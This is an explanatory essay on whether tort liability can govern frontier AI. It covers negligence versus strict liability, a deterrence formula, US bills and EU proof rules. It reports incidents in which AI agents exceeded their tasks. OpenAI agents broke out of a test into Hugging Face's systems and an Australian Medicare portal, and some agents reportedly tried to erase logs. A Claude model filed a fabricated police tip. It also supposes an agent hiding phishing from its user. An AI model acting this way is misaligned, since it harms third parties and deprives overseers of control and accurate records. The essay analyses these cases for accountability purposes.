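# Can Liability Govern Frontier AI? The Assumptions That Harm Can Be Traced and That Developers Can Pay

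## What does liability-based governance of frontier AI propose, and what does it take for granted?

Liability-based governance of artificial intelligence relies on lawsuits, and the damages that courts award in them, to make AI systems safer. It mainly targets frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each company decides for itself how careful to be and pays afterwards if its model hurts someone, whereas under ordinary regulation an agency tells it in advance which tests to run or which products it may not sell. Supporters hope that the payments will be rare, since a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it.

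In the United States, liability-based governance of frontier AI has an unusual mix of supporters. They include law professors who worry about catastrophe, an advocacy group that regards frontier AI as comparable to explosives, senators from both parties and, since the autumn of 2026, senior figures around an administration that dislikes new AI rules. They want quite different laws, but they all assume that harm can be traced and that developers can pay for it.

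### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Under tort law, an injured party can claim compensation from whoever caused the injury. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, which judges have built up case by case and legislatures sometimes amend. The usual claim is negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused harm of a kind for which courts award damages.

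Strict liability removes the breach from that list. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger pays for the resulting injuries, however careful he was. Courts reserve this treatment for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, describes these in *Your AI Breaks It?* as uncommon activities that can create large risks for others even when the people doing them take care. He thinks training frontier AI belongs in the same category.

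His reason is that courts ask a narrow question in negligence cases. If a driver runs over a pedestrian, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people on the road. Weil expects the same of AI cases. Suppose a criminal gets round a model's safeguards and uses it for a huge internet scam. He thinks the developer will probably escape liability if it did the standard fine-tuning, evaluations and red-teaming (paying people to attack the model before release), even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. The court would never consider whether the developer should have trained or released such a model at all, given how little anyone understands it.

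Product liability lies between the two. A manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it took every care in making it, but the claimant has to prove the defect. For a design defect, this often means identifying a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen. An expert witness can do that for a car's fuel tank, but it is much less clear what the safer design would have been for a neural network whose behaviour emerged in training.

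### How a damages award is supposed to change a decision

The economic argument for liability starts with people who never chose to deal with the company. Customers can leave if a chatbot serves them badly, but a bystander whose savings are stolen by an AI agent has no similar way to put pressure on the company. Because the developer and its users get the benefits while strangers bear part of the harm, Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects companies to spend too little on precautions that protect strangers. Damages make the company pay for that harm. If strict liability works as intended, the company will keep spending on precautions until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, which is also where society would want it to stop.

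Whether everything does work depends on two quantities that the textbook version sets at their ideal values. Take a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of some harm. Society gains the fall in that chance times the size of the harm. The firm gains only the damages that it no longer expects to pay:

private gain = Δp × q × min(H, A)

Here Δp is the fall in the probability of harm, q is the chance that a court holds the firm liable if the harm occurs, H is the harm in dollars and A is the firm's assets. The last term is the smaller of H and A, because a firm can lose no more than it has.

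Suppose that a precaution costs $150 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion loss from 0.4% to 0.2%.

| Who is deciding | Chance of liability | Most they can lose | Yearly gain from the precaution | Worth $150 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society, or a firm that always pays in full | 100% | $500 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| A firm liable half the time, with ample assets | 50% | $500 billion | $500 million | Yes |
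| A firm always liable, with $100 billion of assets | 100% | $100 billion | $200 million | Yes |
| A firm liable half the time, with $100 billion of assets | 50% | $100 billion | $100 million | No |

Patchy enforcement or a shortage of money alone still leaves the firm with a good reason to buy the precaution. Together they stop the firm from buying it, and society forgoes a net gain of $850 million a year. An analyst who assessed the courts and the firm's balance sheet separately, and found each tolerable, would miss the failure.

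The firm buys the precaution if q, its chance of liability, times the most it can lose is at least $75 billion, which is the $150 million cost divided by the 0.002 fall in probability. With $100 billion of assets, it buys the precaution only if it expects at least a 75% chance of liability. If that chance stays at one half, it needs at least $150 billion of assets. Once the loss exceeds the firm's assets, a larger catastrophe doesn't make the precaution worth more to the firm. If the loss were $5 trillion instead of $500 billion, the precaution would be worth $10 billion a year to society but still only $100 million to the firm in the bottom row.

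The formula leaves out lost customers, damaged reputations, angry regulators and the scruples of the people in charge, all of which may push a firm towards more care. It also fits strict liability better than negligence. Under negligence, a firm that takes a precaution courts insist on may escape liability completely, so its gain can be larger than the formula gives. But if courts never ask about the precaution, the firm's expected damages are the same with or without it, so the firm gains nothing by taking it. On Weil's account of the narrow inquiry, this second case includes waiting, the most important precaution.

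### The case for lawsuits over rules

Weil argues that liability has an advantage over a licensing agency, even for people concerned about catastrophe, because it requires less agreement. A regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous the models are and how much safety is worth paying for, and experts disagree widely on both. Liability doesn't require settling either question first, because a developer that thinks its model is harmless will pay little if it is right and a lot if it is wrong. The developer also knows more about its own systems than any agency does, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge to do more than a checklist would require.

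Anthropic supported part of this argument in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill. It wrote to lawmakers in favour of deterrence over enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under its proposal, a developer would have shared liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices or relevant standards and this contributed materially to the catastrophe. Weil replied that nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, so a company may follow every best practice and still release a system that it should have held back. I think the formula supports Weil only in part, because strict liability gives the developer a reason to consider whether to release a system at all, but q and A limit how strong that reason is.

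The standard objection is that liability on this scale would stifle innovation. Weil answers that developers and their customers will continue at about the same pace if a new model's benefits well exceed its expected harms, and that society should want a slower pace if they don't. His answer assumes that developers and customers receive most of the benefit. If much of it goes to people who never pay for the model, full liability could hold back some systems that are worth having.

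Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that relying heavily on tort law is premature, because social norms around AI are still forming and judges without technical training could steer the technology by accident. Weil counters that if nobody knows enough to write good rules, that is a reason to let companies choose their own precautions and hold them liable for the results. This argument works better for strict liability than for negligence, where a judge or jury must decide what reasonable care in AI development looks like.

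Weil also concedes that tort suits cannot address some harms. Nobody can sue over widespread misinformation that degrades an election. If one laboratory publishes research that helps its rivals catch up, and a leading developer then rushes out a careless product, the victims of that product have no claim against the laboratory that published the research. Safety research benefits everyone, including competitors, so companies will do too little of it even if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause.

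### Five proposals

None of the five leading American proposals is law. They differ most in what a claimant would have to prove about the developer's conduct.

Weil's proposal is the broadest. Courts would treat training and deploying powerful, poorly understood systems as abnormally dangerous, and developers would pay for all foreseeable harms that result from that danger. He would also add punitive damages for harms that came close to being far worse. *Insuring emerging risks*, a 2024 report on liability and insurance, similarly proposes strict liability for a subset of AI harms, along with wider punitive damages and compulsory insurance for certain uses.

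A bill that Weil helped to design, Rhode Island's SB 358, is narrower. In his example, a user tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal identities, and it hides this from the user. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer neglected and that would have prevented the theft. Under SB 358, they would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then pay. Because some torts depend on a state of mind, the bill also lets a jury presume intent from the machine's behaviour where it would infer intent from a human's, though the developer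 may rebut that presumption.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, which spares courts the question. It applies only to catastrophic harm, and there are four ways to reach that threshold:

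- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of other assets vital to the state;
- property damage of more than $1 billion over twelve months.

Under the bill, deaths and injuries count whether they come from a single event or build up over a year across one developer's models. A developer could not argue in its defense that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The bill exempts deployers (businesses that use a developer's model in their own products or operations), cloud providers, universities and ordinary users.

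The bill covers a developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and controls a model capable of catastrophic harm. The drafters left the number in brackets for each state to settle. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), instead applies the threshold to each model, so a model is covered only if training it took that much computation. The difference could matter in court, because under the bill's wording a company that once made a very large run would also answer for a smaller model that it trained later.

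The drafters wanted to spare victims an "evidentiary maze", in the summary's phrase, and the bill would do so for a single large disaster. For slow or scattered harm it may create a new one, because the family of one person who died would have to show that at least 99 other deaths within twelve months came from the same developer's models. The bill does a lot for q but nothing for A. It requires neither insurance nor a minimum level of capital, although its opening findings describe harms too large for any victim or deployer to absorb or insure against.

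The AI LEAD Act relies on product liability. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it as S.2937 on 29 September 2025, according to Stone (2025), in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, describes it as a bill to classify AI systems as products. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let a claimant sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, and a defective condition that made the system unreasonably dangerous, which is the only ground that carries strict liability.

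Under the *AI LEAD Act*, a claimant alleging careless design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court may also infer a defect from the circumstances if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. "Design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours that appear in the system, so a developer cannot argue that nobody designed what the model did. The bill covers harms ranging from death and property damage to financial loss, injury to reputation and emotional distress. It is also the only one of the three congressional measures known to address developers that cannot pay, in which case the deployer may be held liable instead. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, the bill would apply to any suit that begins after enactment, whenever the harm occurred.

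Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have also proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals only with hacking. The fullest account is a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. The standard for developers is close to negligence, but the bill carries criminal as well as civil penalties. Murphy has talked of prison for executives, a threat that does not depend on how much money the company has.

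On the morning of 1 October, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) called the bill upcoming legislation. Later that day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft is not yet a bill. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their AI agents. Developers could not defend themselves by showing they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.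 This makes Trahan's proposal closer in substance to Weil's than to Hawley and Murphy's.

| Proposal | Standard of fault | Harms covered | Parties liable | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's programme | Strict | Foreseeable harms from the inherent danger of frontier AI, of any size | Developers | Academic proposal; Rhode Island SB 358 is a narrower version |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Strict; no defect needed | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major infrastructure disruption, or over $1 billion in property damage | Frontier developers that contributed to the model; deployers and users exempt | Model text for states, July 2026 |
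| AI LEAD Act | Reasonable care for design and warnings; breach of warranty; strict for dangerous defects | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Developers; deployers that modify or misuse the system, or stand in for an absent or insolvent developer | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| Hawley-Murphy agent bill (葉) | Developers: reasonable safeguards, if they knew or should have known of the hacking ability. Operators: knowledge | Damage and loss from hacking by AI agents | Developers and operators, civilly and criminally | Reported as introduced, October 2026 |
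| Trahan's draft CLAIM Act (Stanciuc) | Liability despite reasonable care | Harm from AI agents, including harm to third parties | Developers | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

The federal measures will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a rival draft that Senate negotiators were circulating that autumn. It would give AI firms a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on the draft's final wording, the override could displace a state statute built on the Future of Life Institute's model.

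### The administration's bet on existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, both regard existing liability law as more effective than new rules. Sacks had also played down the danger, telling CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the public alarm was "becoming a panic".

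Bessent went further in a television interview on 21 September. Researchers at the laboratories had been warning publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, with a probability of up to 10% by one estimate. Bessent accused the companies of issuing such warnings while asking the government to relieve them of liability, and he refused the request. Pringle (2026), in *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*, quotes him as telling the laboratories that they "can slow down any time they want to". Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into another company's database.

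The federal government's emphasis changed during 2026. According to The Fulcrum's summary, a federal policy framework from earlier in the year opposed open-ended liability and would have protected developers when third parties misused their tools. By October, the President's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was warning developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm, but it did not specify the consequences if they failed to do so.

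However, refusing developers a liability shield only preserves victims' existing claims, without adding new ones. The policy's value therefore depends on how far current law can hold a developer liable when its agent misbehaves, and many lawyers doubt that it can do much.

Weil, as Stanciuc reports, has warned that an AI agent might act in ways that would be criminal for a person while current law held nobody responsible. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents a small Australian case as a preview of larger disputes. A man wanted a place in a full fitness class and left the matter to his AI agent, which allegedly broke into the reservation system and removed someone else from the list. In America, a prosecutor would have had to prove intent under the main federal hacking law, but the man did not intend a break-in, and presumably neither did the developer.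 Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised this gap at the Senate hearing on 30 September that preceded the Hawley-Murphy bill.

Civil claims do not require criminal intent, but they still raise the question of fault. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Weil believes that courts can and should impose it. The outcome may depend largely on which activity a judge considers, because the doctrine is meant for uncommon activities. Very few companies train frontier models, but using them is common. If Calo is right, plaintiffs must prove negligence while the norms of reasonable care are still developing. Donald Hawthorne, a practising lawyer, questions in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable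 care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. In October, Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposed three changes to the law.

Other lawyers are more hopeful. Anat Lior of Drexel University points out that courts can find fault without understanding a system's inner workings. If a driverless car runs a red light, that may be evidence enough. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, thinks that consumer-protection and product-liability law already provide much of what is needed, and Calo himself expects negligence suits to push developers towards better testing, as they did in computer security. These arguments suggest that the chance of liability is well above zero, but they do not show that it is high, especially for an agent whose misconduct is far less obvious than running a red light.

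### The two assumptions

Everyone in this debate, from Weil to Bessent, relies on both of the following.

The attribution assumption is that a harm can be traced to a developer and proved against it in court. Someone must find out whose model contributed to the harm, and there must be a legal rule under which that developer owes damages, with evidence good enough to satisfy it. Both the factual and legal steps must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If investigators identify the model in 70% of cases and courts impose liability in 70% of those, q is 49%, about the same as the coin toss in the example above, even though neither step looks especially unreliable.

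The solvency assumption is that the developer, or another party such as an insurer or a fund, can pay the damages. In the formula, A must be at least as large as H. Who pays hardly matters for compensating victims, but it matters a lot for deterrence, because money from someone else changes the developer's behaviour only if the developer faces the cost in advance, for example through a higher premium.

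Neither assumption has to hold perfectly. The developer's incentive to take precautions depends on the share of the harm it expects to bear, which is q multiplied by the fraction of the damages it can pay. A developer that expects to bear 10% of the harm will still buy any precaution whose value to society is more than ten times its cost. It will skip precautions worth less than that, including the $150 million one, which is worth a little under seven times its cost.

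## Can a harmful event be traced to one developer's model?

Before a court can consider whether a developer was at fault, the claimant must notice that an AI system was involved, find out which model it was and whose account ran it, identify the company behind the model, obtain the evidence, and show that the harm would not have happened without the model's behaviour. If she fails at any of these steps, she gets nothing, so q, the chance of liability, is at most her chance of completing them all.

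Three incidents from the summer of 2026 give some idea of the chance of tracing a harmful event to one developer's model. In each, a developer was running its own model for its own purposes, with no customer, deployer or modified copy involved, so these incidents should have been among the easiest to trace.

### Who traced the incidents of 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, detected the July intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole campaign to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company could not identify the model. The attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack soon afterwards, but did not yet know that its own agents were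 behind it.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference to reconstruct what followed. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility the next day. The Record considered it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. The later timeline suggests that OpenAI might have, since it found the credentials on its own, but it needed Hugging Face to explain their significance.

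On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agency did not notice. Emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI did not email the agency until 10 September. It used an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent.

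The Philadelphia police also did not know that an AI model had sent them a tip. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out test tasks on randomly chosen websites when it came to a form for tips about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented sighting. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification went to spam and that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic made it public on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

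| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 9–13 July | 19 June | 18 July |
| What the victim worked out alone | An AI agent had broken in | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who traced it to a model | OpenAI, after comparing notes with the victim | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Days until the developer traced it | 11 | At most 54 | 72 |
| Days until the victim or the public heard | 11 | 83 | At most 83 |

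In all three cases, the link to a particular model came from the developer's own records.

### Noticing that an AI system was involved

Hugging Face had advantages that few victims share. It runs automated monitoring, and the intruder left more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. The Philadelphia police had one short message, written as if by a witness. The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description. A careful detective might have noticed this and dismissed the sender as a crank, but would have had no particular reason to suspect an AI.

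Outsiders sometimes notice attacks that victims miss. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, searched the public records of a service that scans websites for security threats. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that AI agents had been active there since at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incident then known, and connects at least some of the activity to OpenAI. The targets included the University of New Mexico and an Australian government site, and OpenAI had disclosed none of these attacks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*.

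A week later the team published a second batch of findings in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). It described failed hacking attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive, and aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House and several other departments. The Education Department had received more than 200,000 requests from agents on 17 June. Transluce informed the department on 25 September, 100 days later.

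This kind of tracing depends on agents leaving evidence on public websites, so it is little help to someone who lost her savings to a phone scam. Nor can anyone tell from the known incidents what share of all incidents is discovered, because the unnoticed ones aren't counted.

### Identifying the model and its developer

When people use a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can log each request with the account, the time and usually a means of payment. A victim who knows when and where something happened can ask the developer to look for a matching request. Agent identifiers, tags on an agent's requests that point to the provider and the account, would shorten the search. But they would work best for agents that follow the rules. The agents that reached Hugging Face used other people's accounts on four outside services, by OpenAI's count, so part of the visible trail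 led to companies that had nothing to do with the test.

Without the provider's records, investigators have to infer who was responsible from similarities. In the Education Department case, Transluce knew the dates, the tactics and a plausible purpose, since the data the agents sought matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a benchmark published by Google. But more than one laboratory can run that benchmark. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Transluce did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI" and said only that the tactics were consistent with earlier activity. A civil claimant only has to persuade the court that OpenAI was more likely than not responsible, but consistent tactics alone probably won't be enough.

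Specialists can sometimes do better. Asymmetric Security, a forensics startup, tied activity on 55 websites to OpenAI's agents within days of starting work, as Smalley (2026) reported in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*. It had an advantage because others had already connected similar activity to the company.

With an open-weight model, the provider may have no records of its use. During its own investigation, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines because the commercial models it tried first had refused to process the attack data. Hugging Face saw it as a benefit that none of the data left its systems. A criminal who ran GLM-5.2 on his own machines would get the same privacy, and Z.ai would have no user account or log and no way of knowing what he had done with the model.

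Police might still seize his computer and find the model on it, but it may be a modified copy. Further training can remove a model's refusals and change how it writes, which makes resemblance to the original weaker evidence of where the copy came from. Distillation, in which a company trains a new model on an existing model's answers, makes tracing harder still, because the new model has different parameters and a different developer. The claimant may then be able to name both developers without knowing how much of the dangerous behaviour came from each, which leaves the problem of dividing responsibility between them.

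Even when a victim can name the developer, it may be beyond the court's reach. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from Meta, an American company. Patients who receive harmful advice have a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but Meta's legal position is unsettled. Tran also describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. His claim never went ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear such a case and which country's law they should apply.

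Those questions take time and money to resolve even when both countries have working courts and the developer has assets to seize. If the developer has no staff or property in any country that would enforce the judgment, the claimant can win and still collect nothing, and liability deters the developer no more than if it were never identified.

### Obtaining the evidence

American courts give claimants strong powers to demand documents from the other side, but normally only after the claimant has filed a complaint with enough facts to make her case plausible. The facts she needs for the complaint may be in those documents. Some judges let a claimant sue an unnamed defendant and then subpoena whoever is likely to know the name. That works if she can point to one provider, but a judge may well refuse to let her search the logs of every AI company on the chance that one of their models was responsible.

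Trade secrecy is usually a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because judges can order a company to show confidential material to the claimant's lawyers and experts only. But the developer can still contest disclosure, and each dispute about training methods or internal safety tests adds to the cost of a case that may be worth less than the experts' fees.

Missing records are a harder problem. Companies have a duty to preserve evidence when they expect a lawsuit, but they won't expect one over an event that nobody has noticed. On 4 July, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents caused an outage in an internal system. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI repaired the system and deleted the messages the agents had been leaving there for one another. In a negligence case, those messages could help show what the company should have foreseen a few days before its agents attacked someone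 else. The deletion looks like routine cleanup, and OpenAI may have kept copies. Agents may also destroy evidence themselves. Asymmetric reported signs that some had tried to erase records of their activity.

Developers can also overlook evidence in the logs they keep. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases of Claude models getting into real systems. It missed a separate batch, which it found in August only because it was gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, SecurityWeek reported. Developers therefore have to keep logs for longer than it takes to detect an incident. A company that deleted its logs after thirty days would probably have had none left to search in the Medicare, Philadelphia and January cases.

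Preserved models matter as much as logs, because developers replace their models every few months and a test on this year's version proves little about last year's. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack, so experts could in principle run it again. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour. A claimant benefits from such a study but has no say in its scope.

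The contents of these records can decide a case. Anthropic's instructions for the website test ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny, citing the company's report, notes that they did not rule out sending forms. A lawyer arguing that Anthropic had been careless would start with that omission, and would know of it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

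### Showing that the model made the difference

A claimant must normally prove that the model was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. This is easy to prove in the three incidents. No human chose to attack Hugging Face or to write to the Philadelphia police, so the events would not have happened without the model.

A biological attack planned with help from an AI model could be hard to trace to that model. Investigators would have the pathogen, the victims and perhaps some laboratory equipment and purchase records, which might lead them to the attackers. But the model's part could have been a few conversations about which approach to take or why an attempt had failed, and these would leave no mark on the pathogen. The conversations may survive in the provider's logs if the attackers used a commercial model under an account that investigators can find.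 If they ran an open-weight model and wiped the disk, there may be no evidence that they consulted an AI.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* points out that even legitimate work in AI-enabled biology may involve one company's model, another's biological material and a third's laboratory, and none of the companies sees the whole project. An infection can also cross borders and keep causing harm long after the pathogen is released, and some losses may appear late or without a clear causal link.

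Suppose that the conversations do survive. The developer will reply that the attackers could have learned the same things from textbooks, and a simple calculation shows how strong that reply is. Let p₀ be the chance that a group of this kind succeeds without the model and p₁ its chance with the model. If the model's advice never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, the probability that a successful attack needed the model is:

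probability of causation = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model raises an attack's chance of success from 20% (p₀) to 30% (p₁), the probability that a successful attack needed the model's help is one third, because twenty of every thirty successful attacks would have succeeded anyway. A civil court requires a probability above one half, so p₁ must be more than twice p₀. Many American courts use the same doubling test when plaintiffs claim that a chemical caused their disease.

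On statistical evidence alone, this developer would win every case and pay nothing, although a third of the harm in those attacks would not have happened without its model. A second developer whose model raised the chance from 20% to 45% would lose every case and pay for all of the harm, including the part that would have happened anyway. Developers therefore have the least incentive to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that gives moderate help, even if the expected number of deaths is large.

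Evidence about the specific case can outweigh the averages. A conversation in which the attackers describe repeated failures and the model finds their mistake would persuade a jury more than any estimate of p₀. A preserved copy of the model also helps, because researchers can give some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets on a harmless version of the task. Both kinds of evidence depend on a developer having been involved in the model's use and having kept its records.

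### Incident reports and preserved records

OpenAI searched billions of runs and told Australia about a breach that nobody there had noticed. If such voluntary disclosures regularly led to large damages awards, developers would have less reason to search their old logs and more reason to delete them. Stricter liability could therefore lower q, unless the law also compels developers to keep records and report what they find.

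California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a partial answer. It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August at the latest, two weeks earlier than it did. But both limits run from discovery, so neither would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found the breach.

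The California law may not cover any of the three incidents either. It covers loss of control over a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach might fit this last description, but a false police tip would not.

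The reports also go to the state rather than to victims, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The state may therefore learn which model caused a disaster while victims still have to find out for themselves. Stanciuc reports that the White House task force's warning came late on the day Anthropic revealed the police tip. The warning covers more kinds of incident than SB 53 but also gives victims no right to see anything.

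The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, deals with evidence more directly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the week of OpenAI's announcement. Developers would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (automatic records of what a system did), according to Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

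That penalty would give a developer a reason to keep records that might be used against it, which ordinary liability does not. But if the duty to keep records begins only once the developer knows of an incident, it will not save logs deleted before then. Nor can a duty on developers preserve conversations that took place on someone else's computer.

### Europe's new rules of proof

The European Union has done more to help claimants prove their case. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. As in American product liability, the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

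Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

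The rule that could matter most for AI applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the court will presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but a developer with poor records will find this hard, so the directive gives companies a reason to keep good ones.

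It also lets a claimant pursue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU when the manufacturer is based elsewhere. But she must know whose product harmed her before she can use any of these rules. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which may include some open-weight releases. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for it.

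The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If the three incidents had happened in Europe under the new rules, Hugging Face, the health agency and the police would have had no claim under it.

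The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have filled part of that gap. It covered fault-based claims under national law, which companies as well as individuals can bring and which can include purely financial losses where national law allows. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems even before a claimant sued, and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness led to the system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, and that proof is missing when the output was advice and nobody kept a copy.

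## Who is liable when many parties contribute to the harm?

Even when the logs survive and nobody disputes which model was involved, several companies and people may have contributed to the harm, and each has an interest in blaming the others. A hypothetical case shows how American courts might decide who is liable.

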